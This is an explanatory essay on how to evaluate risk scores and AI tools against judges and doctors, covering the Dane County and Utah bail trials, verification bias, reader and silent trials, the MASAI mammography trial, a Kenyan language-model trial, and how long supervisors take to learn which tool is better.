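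The calculation requires that the advice is assigned purely at random, that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in others, and that the advice affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. It doesn't require the files to contain everything the judge knew, an assumption that weakened many comparisons based on past records.

If the last condition fails, G is no longer the same in both groups. Suppose the judge reads the risk score aloud and frightens ten defendants, whom he would have released anyway, into behaving well. The court then records ten fewer failures and ten more people who behaved well. The formula counts this as 20 fewer errors, but ten of those are needless bails that the judge did not actually avoid.

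### Why the machine alone gets only a range

In the same example, suppose the machine recommended release for 650 people in each group. When the advice was hidden, the judge released 560, of whom 70 failed, and set bail for the other 90. When he saw the advice, he released 585, of whom 66 failed, and set bail for the other 65.

Let m be the number who would fail if the court released all 650. Based on the first group, m is between 70 and 160, and based on the second, it is between 66 and 131. Since the groups are alike, both ranges must hold, so m is between 70 and 131.

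The machine alone would release m people who fail and set needless bail for G − (650 − m). The judge alone released 150 people who failed and set needless bail for G − 600. G cancels again:

machine's errors − judge's errors = 2m − 200

The machine could therefore make anywhere from 60 fewer errors per 1,000 than the judge alone to 62 more. More cases of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range much without assumptions about the people whom only the judge would have held to bail. Such a range is narrow if the judge and the machine mostly agree about whom to release.

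### The trial in Dane County

The advice in Dane County, Wisconsin, came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring formula that researchers finished in 2013 with funding from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula, which each county adapts to its own laws and resources, turns the scores into a recommendation.

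*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. If a case number was even, staff printed the assessment for the commissioner (the judicial officer) and the lawyers on both sides, and if it was odd, the software blocked printing. Everyone in the courtroom knew the number and could spot a mistake, and no official could think of a way to manipulate it.

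Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Using only first arrests reduces the risk that a commissioner remembers a defendant's score from an earlier hearing. Their preprint gives the counts for both groups.

| | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without bail, PSA agreed | 510 | 543 |
| Judge released without bail, PSA recommended bail | 195 | 162 |
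| Judge set bail, PSA recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Judge set bail, PSA agreed | 149 | 173 |
| Disagreements | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

Seeing the recommendation raised the commissioner's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so he took some notice of it. But he set bail about equally often without the advice (25.2% of cases) and with it (25.6%). Since the advice changed which people he set bail for but not how many, it could reduce errors only if it led him to choose riskier people than he would have chosen himself.

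Showing judges the PSA's recommendations apparently didn't make their decisions more accurate. Using new crimes as the outcome to predict, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the overall error rate, in releases that ended in a new crime, or in needless bail. The results were similar for men and women, for white and non-white defendants, and for cases where the PSA recommended bail and those where it recommended release. But with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, an improvement of two or three percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

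They also searched for the kinds of case in which the commissioner should see the PSA. Their best rule showed it to him only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was set. This rule lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing him the PSA.

### Would the formula have done better by itself?

The clearest result about the PSA deciding alone is that it would have set needless bail more often than the commissioner. This result doesn't depend on guessing the missing outcomes. In the group without advice, the commissioner released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail. If a quarter of them committed a new crime, the same share as among all 1,891 first arrests, the PSA would have set needless bail for the other 146. It would also have released the 89 people for whom only the commissioner set bail. Even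 if all 89 would have committed no new crime, the PSA would still have set 57 more needless bails than the commissioner.

Under the same assumption, the PSA would have avoided releasing 49 people who went on to commit a crime, but up to 89 of the people it released instead might have committed one. If both kinds of error count equally, the PSA makes between 8 and 186 more errors than the commissioner in 943 cases. The lower figure is too close to zero to rule out chance.

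This rough calculation agrees with the full analysis. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the commissioner clearly better than the PSA only when they counted a needless bail as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100. Among non-white defendants, the PSA made significantly more errors than the commissioner even when both kinds of error counted equally.

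This is partly because the formula was harsher than the commissioner. In the cases the commissioner decided alone, the formula recommended bail 36% of the time and the commissioner set it 25% of the time. A cut-off that recommended bail as often as the commissioner set it might have given a different result, since the scores could contain useful information even if the recommendation drawn from them is too strict.

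Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's nine facts to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too would have set bail needlessly much more often than the commissioner, but its rate of releasing people who offended was not clearly different. Llama 3 is an old model, and it had only those facts, not the police account of the arrest or anything said at the hearing, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full file.

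Researchers can reuse the trial to test a newer program without first running it in a courtroom, because the bounds require only the program's answer in each case. The data are public, but to test a program that reads police statements, researchers would also need those statements.

### What happened in the courtroom

Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the trial's design guarantees their assumptions, but Greiner and colleagues' account of the hearings raises some doubts. The commissioner usually mentioned the assessment when he announced his decision, and if he forgot, a member of staff often brought it up. Defendants could therefore hear how risky they were according to the formula, which might have affected some of them directly.

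The recommendations also covered supervision after release. If a commissioner who saw the PSA ordered more check-ins for someone he would have released anyway, the advice could change that person's behaviour without changing the bail decision. The analysis treats release with the extra check-ins and release without them as the same decision.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He told the researchers that as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing what it would have shown in cases where he couldn't see it. If so, the PSA partly shaped some of his decisions even when he didn't see it, and the trial would understate the effect of introducing it to someone who had never used it. The results also largely reflect one man's decisions, and another commissioner might have used the advice better or worse.

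Hanson called the PSA the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. When the researchers asked what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail, he said he would be "astonished". More than two years of using the PSA had made him confident in it, but he had not seen how the same cases would have gone without it.

### The final results

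Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report on the whole trial after following defendants for two years. Commissioners who saw the PSA moved modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

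These changes had no detectable effect on what happened afterwards. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither certain. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Selection could explain some of this, since high scorers who were released may have been lower-risk than those who stayed in jail.

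The other explanation is that bail had little effect on how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if the court set low bail. Even perfect predictions could do little to reduce crime if the bail decision made no difference to the other 95%. Equal crime rates in the two groups are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the commissioner's decisions.

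This is also a problem for the error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues count bail as correct if the person would have failed without it. But if the person would have failed with bail as well, setting it achieved nothing. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that accounting for both possible outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions.

The county stopped randomising four years before the final report. In Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a county manager announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports the finding of no effect and describes the PSA as still in use.

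### Harsher judges in Utah

A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, produced a different pattern. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests there. The researchers assigned each defendant permanently to one group. Judges made the first bail decision from files, with no hearing, so no one could read a score aloud to the defendant. This makes it more plausible than in Dane County that the advice affected defendants only through the judge's decision.

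The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. They set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases without the advice and 46.1% with it. The share of defendants they released without bail was about 18% without the advice and 24% with it.

The subtraction used for Dane County also works on the percentages Imai and colleagues publish. Per 1,000 cases, judges without the PSA released about 183 people, 22 of whom were rearrested within two years. Judges with it released about 236, of whom 30 were rearrested. Showing the PSA therefore led to about 8 more releases that ended in a rearrest and 45 fewer needless bails. If both errors count equally, the PSA lowered the error rate by nearly four percentage points. Showing it was still better overall unless a release that ends in a rearrest is more than about five times as bad as a needless bail.

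It doesn't follow that the PSA was good at distinguishing defendants who would be rearrested from those who wouldn't. About 16% of the additional people released were rearrested, roughly the same as the 17% among those given bail when judges didn't see the PSA. If judges set bail for four in five defendants and most of those wouldn't be rearrested if released, almost anything that makes judges more lenient reduces the number of errors. Advice to release a few more people at random might have worked about as well.

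Imai and colleagues propose to account for the effect of bail by dividing defendants into four types. Safe defendants would not offend with or without bail, and hopeless ones would offend either way. Preventable cases offend only if released without bail. Backlash cases offend only if the judge sets bail, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A conventional risk score groups safe and backlash cases together because neither would offend if released without bail, even though bail is unnecessary for safe defendants and harmful in backlash cases.

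No one sees the same person both with and without bail, so the method must also assume that the researchers have all the information that influenced the judge. That would be hard to believe of a live hearing, but it is plausible in Utah, where the researchers obtained the files, including the arresting officer's sworn statement. If the assumption holds, they can also calculate how well the machine alone would do, instead of only putting bounds on it.

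Imai (2026) reported preliminary results in slides for a January 2026 talk with the same title. When the analysis included what defendants do under bail, it was more often unclear whether judges did better with the PSA. A trial of a score built on the four types was being planned. According to Harvard Impact Labs' *Triage Scores*, the researchers are developing such scores with a prosecutor's office in Norfolk and a legal aid organisation in Philadelphia.

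### Why studies of judges and scores disagree

A machine may predict fairly well without beating a judge, and it may beat a judge without improving the judge's decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on accuracy, comparisons with humans, and effects on decisions separately. They cite an earlier review in which six pretrial tools, including the PSA, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.64 to 0.73. Comparisons of machines with humans gave mixed results. Giving judges risk scores had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing.

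The studies test different models, so a poor result for the PSA in Wisconsin doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, in which a model beat New York's judges. The PSA, like most tools that courts use, is a simple point system, and its points appear to come from a standard regression with the results rounded to whole numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues' model was more flexible and was trained on local records.

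Studies also differ in whether they hold leniency constant. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used information that it lacked.

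This looks like the opposite of the Dane County result, where the commissioner did at least as well as the PSA on needless bail. But the PSA was harsher than he was, and a fairer comparison would have adjusted its cut-off. He may also belong to the skilled minority, whose performance is hidden when results are averaged over many judges. The trial had only one main commissioner, so it can't show how typical he is.

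Judges may also reject good predictions because they have other aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, yet judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, whom courts have long regarded as less to blame.

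If judges can ignore the advice, introducing it may change little. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* gives this as the reason risk tools have done little to reduce cash bail and detention. A county that changes its bail policy at the same time may see a much larger effect. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (PSA) found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after such a package of reforms, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The result is encouraging for the package as a whole, but it doesn't show that the PSA improved anyone's judgement, because other policies changed too and the county had already been using a different risk tool.

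The same kind of trial can show a benefit outside the courts. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether child-protection supervisors saw a risk score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw the score, they arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities didn't widen.

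One likely reason for the contrast with Dane County is that foster care and family services change a child's situation far more than a few hundred dollars of bail changes a defendant's, so better targeting has a larger effect. Fewer reports do not necessarily mean less maltreatment, however, because a child moved to a foster home has contact with different adults, who may be more or less likely to report a problem.

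## How medicine tests a machine without letting it decide

Medicine can test a machine in ways a court can't, because a later scan or another doctor may find a cancer that nobody biopsied. Some of these tests show whether the machine is better than the doctor, but others show only whether the doctor does better with the machine's help.

### Correcting for people nobody checked

The method that affects patients least uses old records. Suppose 1,000 people are tested for cancer, perhaps by a program that reads scans. Doctors biopsy everyone who tests positive, but only a tenth of those who test negative.

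| Test result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Negative | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the test caught 60 of 63 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%. But if the 810 unbiopsied negatives have cancer at the same rate as the 90 biopsied ones, there are 30 cancers among the negatives and 90 in all. Sensitivity then falls to 67%, while specificity rises from 69% (87 of 127 healthy people) to 96% (870 of 910).

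Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983. For sensitivity, the formula is

sensitivity = P₊c₊ ÷ (P₊c₊ + P₋c₋)

Here P₊ and P₋ are the shares of people who test positive and negative, and c₊ and c₋ are the shares of biopsied people in each group who have cancer. In the example this is 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.033), or 67%.

This is again the missing-at-random assumption, that among people with the same test result, those whom doctors biopsy are typical of the rest. Researchers can relax the assumption a little by doing the calculation separately for each kind of patient. According to *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the disease may then affect who gets a biopsy, but only through the test result and the recorded facts, such as what the doctor saw on other images.

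Doctors who biopsy on suspicion break this assumption if they don't record what made them suspicious. Suppose they chose the 90 negatives this way, and only one in 200 of the other 810 has cancer. Those 810 then add about 4 cancers instead of 27, and the true sensitivity is about 90%, much closer to the uncorrected 95% than to the corrected 67%.

If the files record the reason for suspicion, the estimate improves, but it may rest on very few cases. Suppose 100 of the 900 negatives had a lump. Doctors biopsied 60 of them and found 3 cancers, and they found none in 30 biopsies of people without a lump. Scaling these rates up gives an estimate of 5 cancers among the negatives, for a sensitivity of 92%. But 30 biopsies could all come back clear by chance even if 9% of the people without a lump had cancer. At that rate, the test would have missed about 70 cancers among those 800 people.

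Even if the assumption holds, chance makes the corrected sensitivity imprecise. With 3 cancers in 90 biopsies, the 95% interval for the cancer rate runs from under 1% to over 9%, so the corrected sensitivity could be anywhere from 41% to 91%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* used simulations to show that the correction works poorly when there are few false negatives. It gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if the result is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about the men below it.

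Researchers can compare a machine with a doctor by treating them as two tests on the same people. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes versions of the correction for two or three screening tests. But if everyone flagged by either the machine or the doctor had a biopsy, researchers don't need the correction to tell which is more sensitive. Cancers that both missed would lower both sensitivities but couldn't change which was higher.

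If doctors biopsied only the masses they found suspicious, records from before the machine arrived contain no results for masses that only the machine would have flagged, so the correction lacks the data it needs. Like a court's past records, these records also can't show whether the doctor would have done better with the machine.

### Reader studies

In a reader study, doctors read old cases, some with the machine's output and some without. No patient's treatment depends on the doctors' answers, so researchers can assign the cases freely and score the machine by itself. A reader study can therefore answer both questions, provided the researchers know the truth about each case.

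Researchers can check a reading of a scan against what happened later, such as a biopsy result or several years without cancer. But doctors order most biopsies because they saw something suspicious, so a collection of biopsied cancers contains few that doctors tend to overlook, which makes doctors look better than they are. Researchers can reduce this bias by including earlier scans of people whose cancer surfaced later.

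For many chest conditions, later records don't help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that most have no definitive test, and that doctors order the tests that do exist only for some patients. An enlarged heart, for example, shows up only on images, in chest surgery or at autopsy.

Agarwal and colleagues (revised 2025) therefore used expert opinion as the truth. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York estimated how likely each condition was in 324 former Stanford patients. The researchers counted a condition as present if the average estimate was above 50%. The panel judged every case, so no outcome was missing.

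The experiment involved 227 other radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history, and with and without predictions from CheXpert, a program that was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. On the two main groups of conditions, the program had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the program's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have scored 0.88.

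Yet seeing the program's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it shrank the average gap between their estimates and the program's by 18%. The predictions improved accuracy when the program gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced accuracy when the probability was intermediate. They also reduced accuracy when the radiologist had been confident, without the program, that nothing was wrong.

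Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the program too little weight relative to their own reading. This alone would only have reduced the benefit, because their estimates would still have moved in the right direction. The more harmful mistake was treating the program as an independent second opinion. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow and the program's prediction is based on the same shadow, the prediction adds little new information, and a radiologist who adds the two together counts the shadow twice.

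The average change is near zero because gains and losses almost exactly cancel. In about a quarter of readings, a radiologist who made the second mistake should still have benefited from the program, and in those readings radiologists' estimates did move closer to the panel's, by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other three quarters, their estimates moved 0.03 to 0.04 further away.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded from these results that most cases should go either to the program alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. A hospital that requires a doctor to decide every case can't send any to the program alone, but it could still hide the program's output when its prediction is uncertain.

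The experiment's main weakness is that it treats the panel's diagnoses as the truth. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia and the panel recognises only 90 of them. A perfect machine would find all 100, but 10 of its findings would be counted as false alarms. A doctor who found only the panel's 90 would get a perfect score. A comparison with a panel therefore measures how closely the machine and the doctors agree with specialists, and it can't show that a machine is better than those specialists.

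Agarwal and colleagues reply that patients would benefit if ordinary diagnoses came closer to the consensus of five experienced specialists, and they are probably right. Their results also held when they defined the truth in other ways, for instance by the opinions of the other participants. But all these definitions rest on radiologists' opinions, so none would reveal a mistake that radiologists generally make.

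Doctors may also behave differently when no patient is waiting. In this experiment they apparently didn't, since the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients. The program's score is more dated than the findings about people, because CheXpert is from 2019 and a current program with access to the clinical history might do considerably better.

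Researchers use the same design for language models, with written cases instead of images. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians were randomly assigned to work through five case histories with or without access to GPT-4. Experts developed the cases from real patients and revealed the information in stages, as it would emerge in a clinic. Although the trial was randomised, it was closer to a reader study than to a test in clinical care, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

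### Silent trials

A program can do well on old cases and still fail on its first day in a clinic. A silent trial can reveal this before anyone relies on the program. Researchers record the program's prediction for each new patient without showing it to the doctors, and later add the doctors' decision and what happened to the patient.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that often goes away by itself but sometimes needs surgery. The program predicts from an ultrasound image whether the kidney has an obstruction that will need surgery. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.90 on images held back from the original data.

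From August to December 2020, a research team ran the program on images from clinic visits while the clinical team treated the children as usual. On these 523 kidneys, the area under the ROC curve fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. At its set threshold the program flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

The new patients were younger on average, but the main cause was the file format. The program had learned from JPEG images, and the new ones were PNGs. Once the researchers saved the images as JPEGs, the area rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the program reached 0.91 or more in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. Testing the program on more of the original images would not have revealed the fault. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also stress the value of evaluating a program locally in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*.

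The trial could not show whether the program was better than the surgeons, because Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had an operation. This definition made the surgeons' decisions correct automatically. If they operated on a kidney that would have recovered without surgery, and the program had correctly predicted recovery, the program's prediction was counted as wrong.

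A silent trial can compare a machine with doctors if it has a source of correct diagnoses other than the doctors' own judgments. In cancer screening, some of these can come from a cancer registry, which records diagnoses across a whole region, no matter which hospital made them. Suppose radiologists screen 10,000 women, recall 200 for more tests and find 50 cancers. A program whose results the radiologists can't see also flags 200 women, including 45 of those 50. Over the next two years, the registry records breast cancer in another 20 of the women screened, 12 of whom the program had flagged. Of the 70 known cancers, the radiologists found 50 (71%) and the program flagged 57 (81%).

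This way of counting favours the radiologists. When only they notice a slow-growing cancer, a biopsy confirms it and they get the credit, while one that only the program flags counts as a false alarm unless it surfaces within two years. A program that still scores higher is probably better. But some of the 12 women may have had no cancer at the time of the scan, and the program may have flagged something harmless. Researchers can check this by comparing the place it marked with the place where the tumour appeared.

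Even with a registry, nobody learns which slow cancers both the radiologists and the program missed, or which treated cancers would never have caused harm.

The true outcome is easier to obtain when it doesn't depend on a test. At London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, researchers silently ran a program that predicted how long children with heart disease would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* covers 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, and the hospital could record the length of each stay. To find out whether the program predicted better than the doctors, a hospital would also have to ask the doctors for their own predictions at admission, which hospitals don't usually do.

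Hiding the output also keeps doctors from acting on a warning, which matters because if the treated patient recovers, the warning may later look like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study showing that this effect can make a successful program seem to be getting worse. But a trial that hides the output can't show how doctors would use it.

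The hospital must also decide what to do if the program flags a serious illness that the doctors missed. Telling the doctor would protect the patient, but it would also let the program influence care in the cases that matter most for the comparison. In one chest X-ray evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, reviewers saw only anonymised output after the fact, and the design ruled out any action for individual patients. That kept the program from influencing care, and hospital managers could approve the study as a service evaluation. But if the program had found a missed cancer, the patient would not have benefited.

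Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. El Arab and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies that met their criteria for evidence on clinical AI after its development. Few of these observed a program in live or nearly live use. El Arab and colleagues describe the silent phase as "methodologically variable and not yet standardised". They cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use different names for silent trials, report different things about them and have no formal guidance to follow. A reader who learns that a program "passed a silent trial" therefore still needs to find out whether anyone compared it with doctors or followed up the patients it had cleared.

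### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a trial of mammography screening in southwest Sweden, gives the strongest evidence so far on whether doctors do better with a machine. It randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The ethics authority waived written consent, but women could opt out, and only 172 did.

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in European screening. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read each mammogram in roughly the riskiest tenth, and one radiologist read each of the others. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were supposed to read the images before switching on the program's marks on suspicious areas.

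*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they were told to recall her unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Pathology reports and the regional cancer registry showed which women had cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) gives the final results. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

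| | With the program (53,043 women) | Two radiologists without it (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with the program found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Random assignment should make the total number of cancers about the same in both groups, so the missing outcomes cancel, as in the Dane County bail trial. The program therefore helped radiologists find 76 cancers they would otherwise have missed, or slightly fewer after allowing for the difference in group size.

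The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. There were 12% fewer per 1,000 women in the group with the program, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable, so the trial showed that the program didn't raise the rate unacceptably, but not that it lowered it. Fewer interval cancers were invasive (75 with the program against 89 without) and fewer were large (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

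Radiologists with the program found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer surfaced in their group over the next two years. In total, the program group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355. Chance would produce a difference this large in only about one in fifty trials. For most of the extra cancers, the control group probably had similar ones that nobody had found after two years.

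The two radiologists' published sensitivity of 73.8% is probably too high because of those hidden cancers. If the control group also contained 420 cancers, the radiologists found only 62% of them.

Whether the extra detections helped the women depends on what the tumours would have done if left undetected. Some might have killed a woman years later, while others might never have caused symptoms. Hernström and colleagues saw grounds for optimism because 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, mostly small and with no spread to the lymph nodes, and the mildest kind of non-invasive tumour did not increase. If the program mainly brought diagnoses forward, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers among the women in its group. That drop should be smaller if many of the cancers it found were harmless.

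MASAI compared one or two radiologists using the program with two working without it, so it did not test whether the program was better than a radiologist. The program determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, displayed a score and marked suspicious areas, and the trial can't show which of these helped. The radiologists also knew which group each mammogram belonged to.

Researchers could learn more about the program by running it on the control group's stored mammograms. This would be a silent trial of more than 50,000 women whose registry results are already available.

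### Letting either reader raise the alarm

A screening programme can compare a machine with a doctor by having each read every mammogram without seeing the other's answer. If either flags a mammogram, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman. The machine can lead to a biopsy that the doctors wouldn't have ordered, but it can't rule out a recall when a doctor has flagged the mammogram.

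Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues ran a Swedish study of this kind. The trade news site AuntMinnie reports that the program alone performed as well as two radiologists, and that replacing one of the two with the program reduced false alarms overall. The study is better evidence of the program's own ability than MASAI, because the researchers could work out what would have happened if they had followed the program alone.

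The design does not remove selective verification completely. If the radiologists discuss an alarm and dismiss it, the woman has no further tests, and the program gets no credit for a cancer they wrongly dismissed, so the comparison again favours the doctors. The design also suits screening better than most of medicine, because in screening the only extra burden on a patient is a recall for more tests.

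### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Most published trials of clinical AI report success. In 2024, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviewed 86 trials and found that 70 had a positive result for their main outcome. Trials with disappointing results may be less likely to be published. One exception is a large trial of a language model in Kenya, in which experts rated the model's advice highly but the advice did not measurably improve patients' health.

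Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues worked with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025 for *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw the patients. As an officer typed the consultation notes, GPT-4o used them to suggest a diagnosis and treatment, which the officer could accept, change or ignore.

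The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients. An officer who saw the advice for some patients would have applied what they learned from it to the others, as the commissioner in Dane County apparently did with the risk scores. Randomising officers makes the result less precise, since a few unusually good or bad officers can affect the result for hundreds of patients.

Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the direction reversed, to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the model (95% interval: 13 fewer to 1 more). A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

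Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations did see an improvement. When officers had the model, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. NIHR Birmingham BRC, the university research centre involved, emphasised this improvement in the headline of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

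Better decisions might not change the main outcome, because many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and two weeks is too short to see the harm from untreated high blood pressure. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as death and hospital admission. The experts judged what the officers had written down, so the model may also have improved the notes more than the care.

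The trial had no group in which the model decided alone, so it tested only whether clinicians do better with the model than without it. The experts did, however, review 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious warning, and they judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered their response justified in only 28%. By the experts' standard, officers often should have followed the model more closely.

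The review covered only cases where the model had raised an alarm, so it left out problems that an officer noticed and the model missed. It therefore doesn't show that the model is the better clinician overall. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer ones to reason better.

To compare the model and the clinicians directly, researchers could run a current model on the notes of a random sample of control-group patients. Experts would then judge the model's plan and the officer's without knowing which was which. The comparison would still depend on expert opinion, and on notes that cover only what the officer thought to ask about. But it would include the cases in which the model raised no alarm, and it would put no patient at risk.

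## What supervision looks like after years of use

The Kenyan trial lasted a few months, but a hospital that buys a program may use it for years. A supervisor collects more evidence in that time, but the program, the patients and her own skill may change before she has learned much from the evidence.

### How long learning takes

Suppose the radiologist with the better machine follows her own judgement in every case and counts the machine's successes and errors. On average, she must see about 40 masses before her belief rises from 50% to 95%. That is a rise of 2.94 in log-odds. Each biopsy adds 0.226 on average, so she needs 13 biopsies, and she biopsies 32% of the masses she sees.

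A lower prevalence alone doesn't make this take much longer. If 1% of the masses were cancers instead of 20%, she would need about 63, because she would still biopsy many harmless masses, and those biopsies test the machine too. In screening, however, radiologists order further tests far less often. Suppose 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, and the radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The machine has either a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, or a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%. She sends only 24 women in 1,000 for further tests, so she needs to screen about 2,400 women to reach 95%.

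Halving the gap in accuracy between the two possible machines roughly quadruples the number of cases she needs. If the program for the masses is right either 82% or 78% of the time, a biopsy adds only 0.005 on average, and she needs about 600 biopsies.

| Cases she sees | Large gap between the possible machines | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious masses, 20% cancers | 40 | 1,900 |
| Screening mammograms, 0.5% cancers | 2,400 | 107,000 |

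In the screening row, a small gap means that the better program has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 98.2%, while the worse one has 78% and 97.8%. With that gap, the better program detects 4 more of every 100 cancers. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year would need more than 20 years to recognise the better program if the gap is small, and about six months if it is large.

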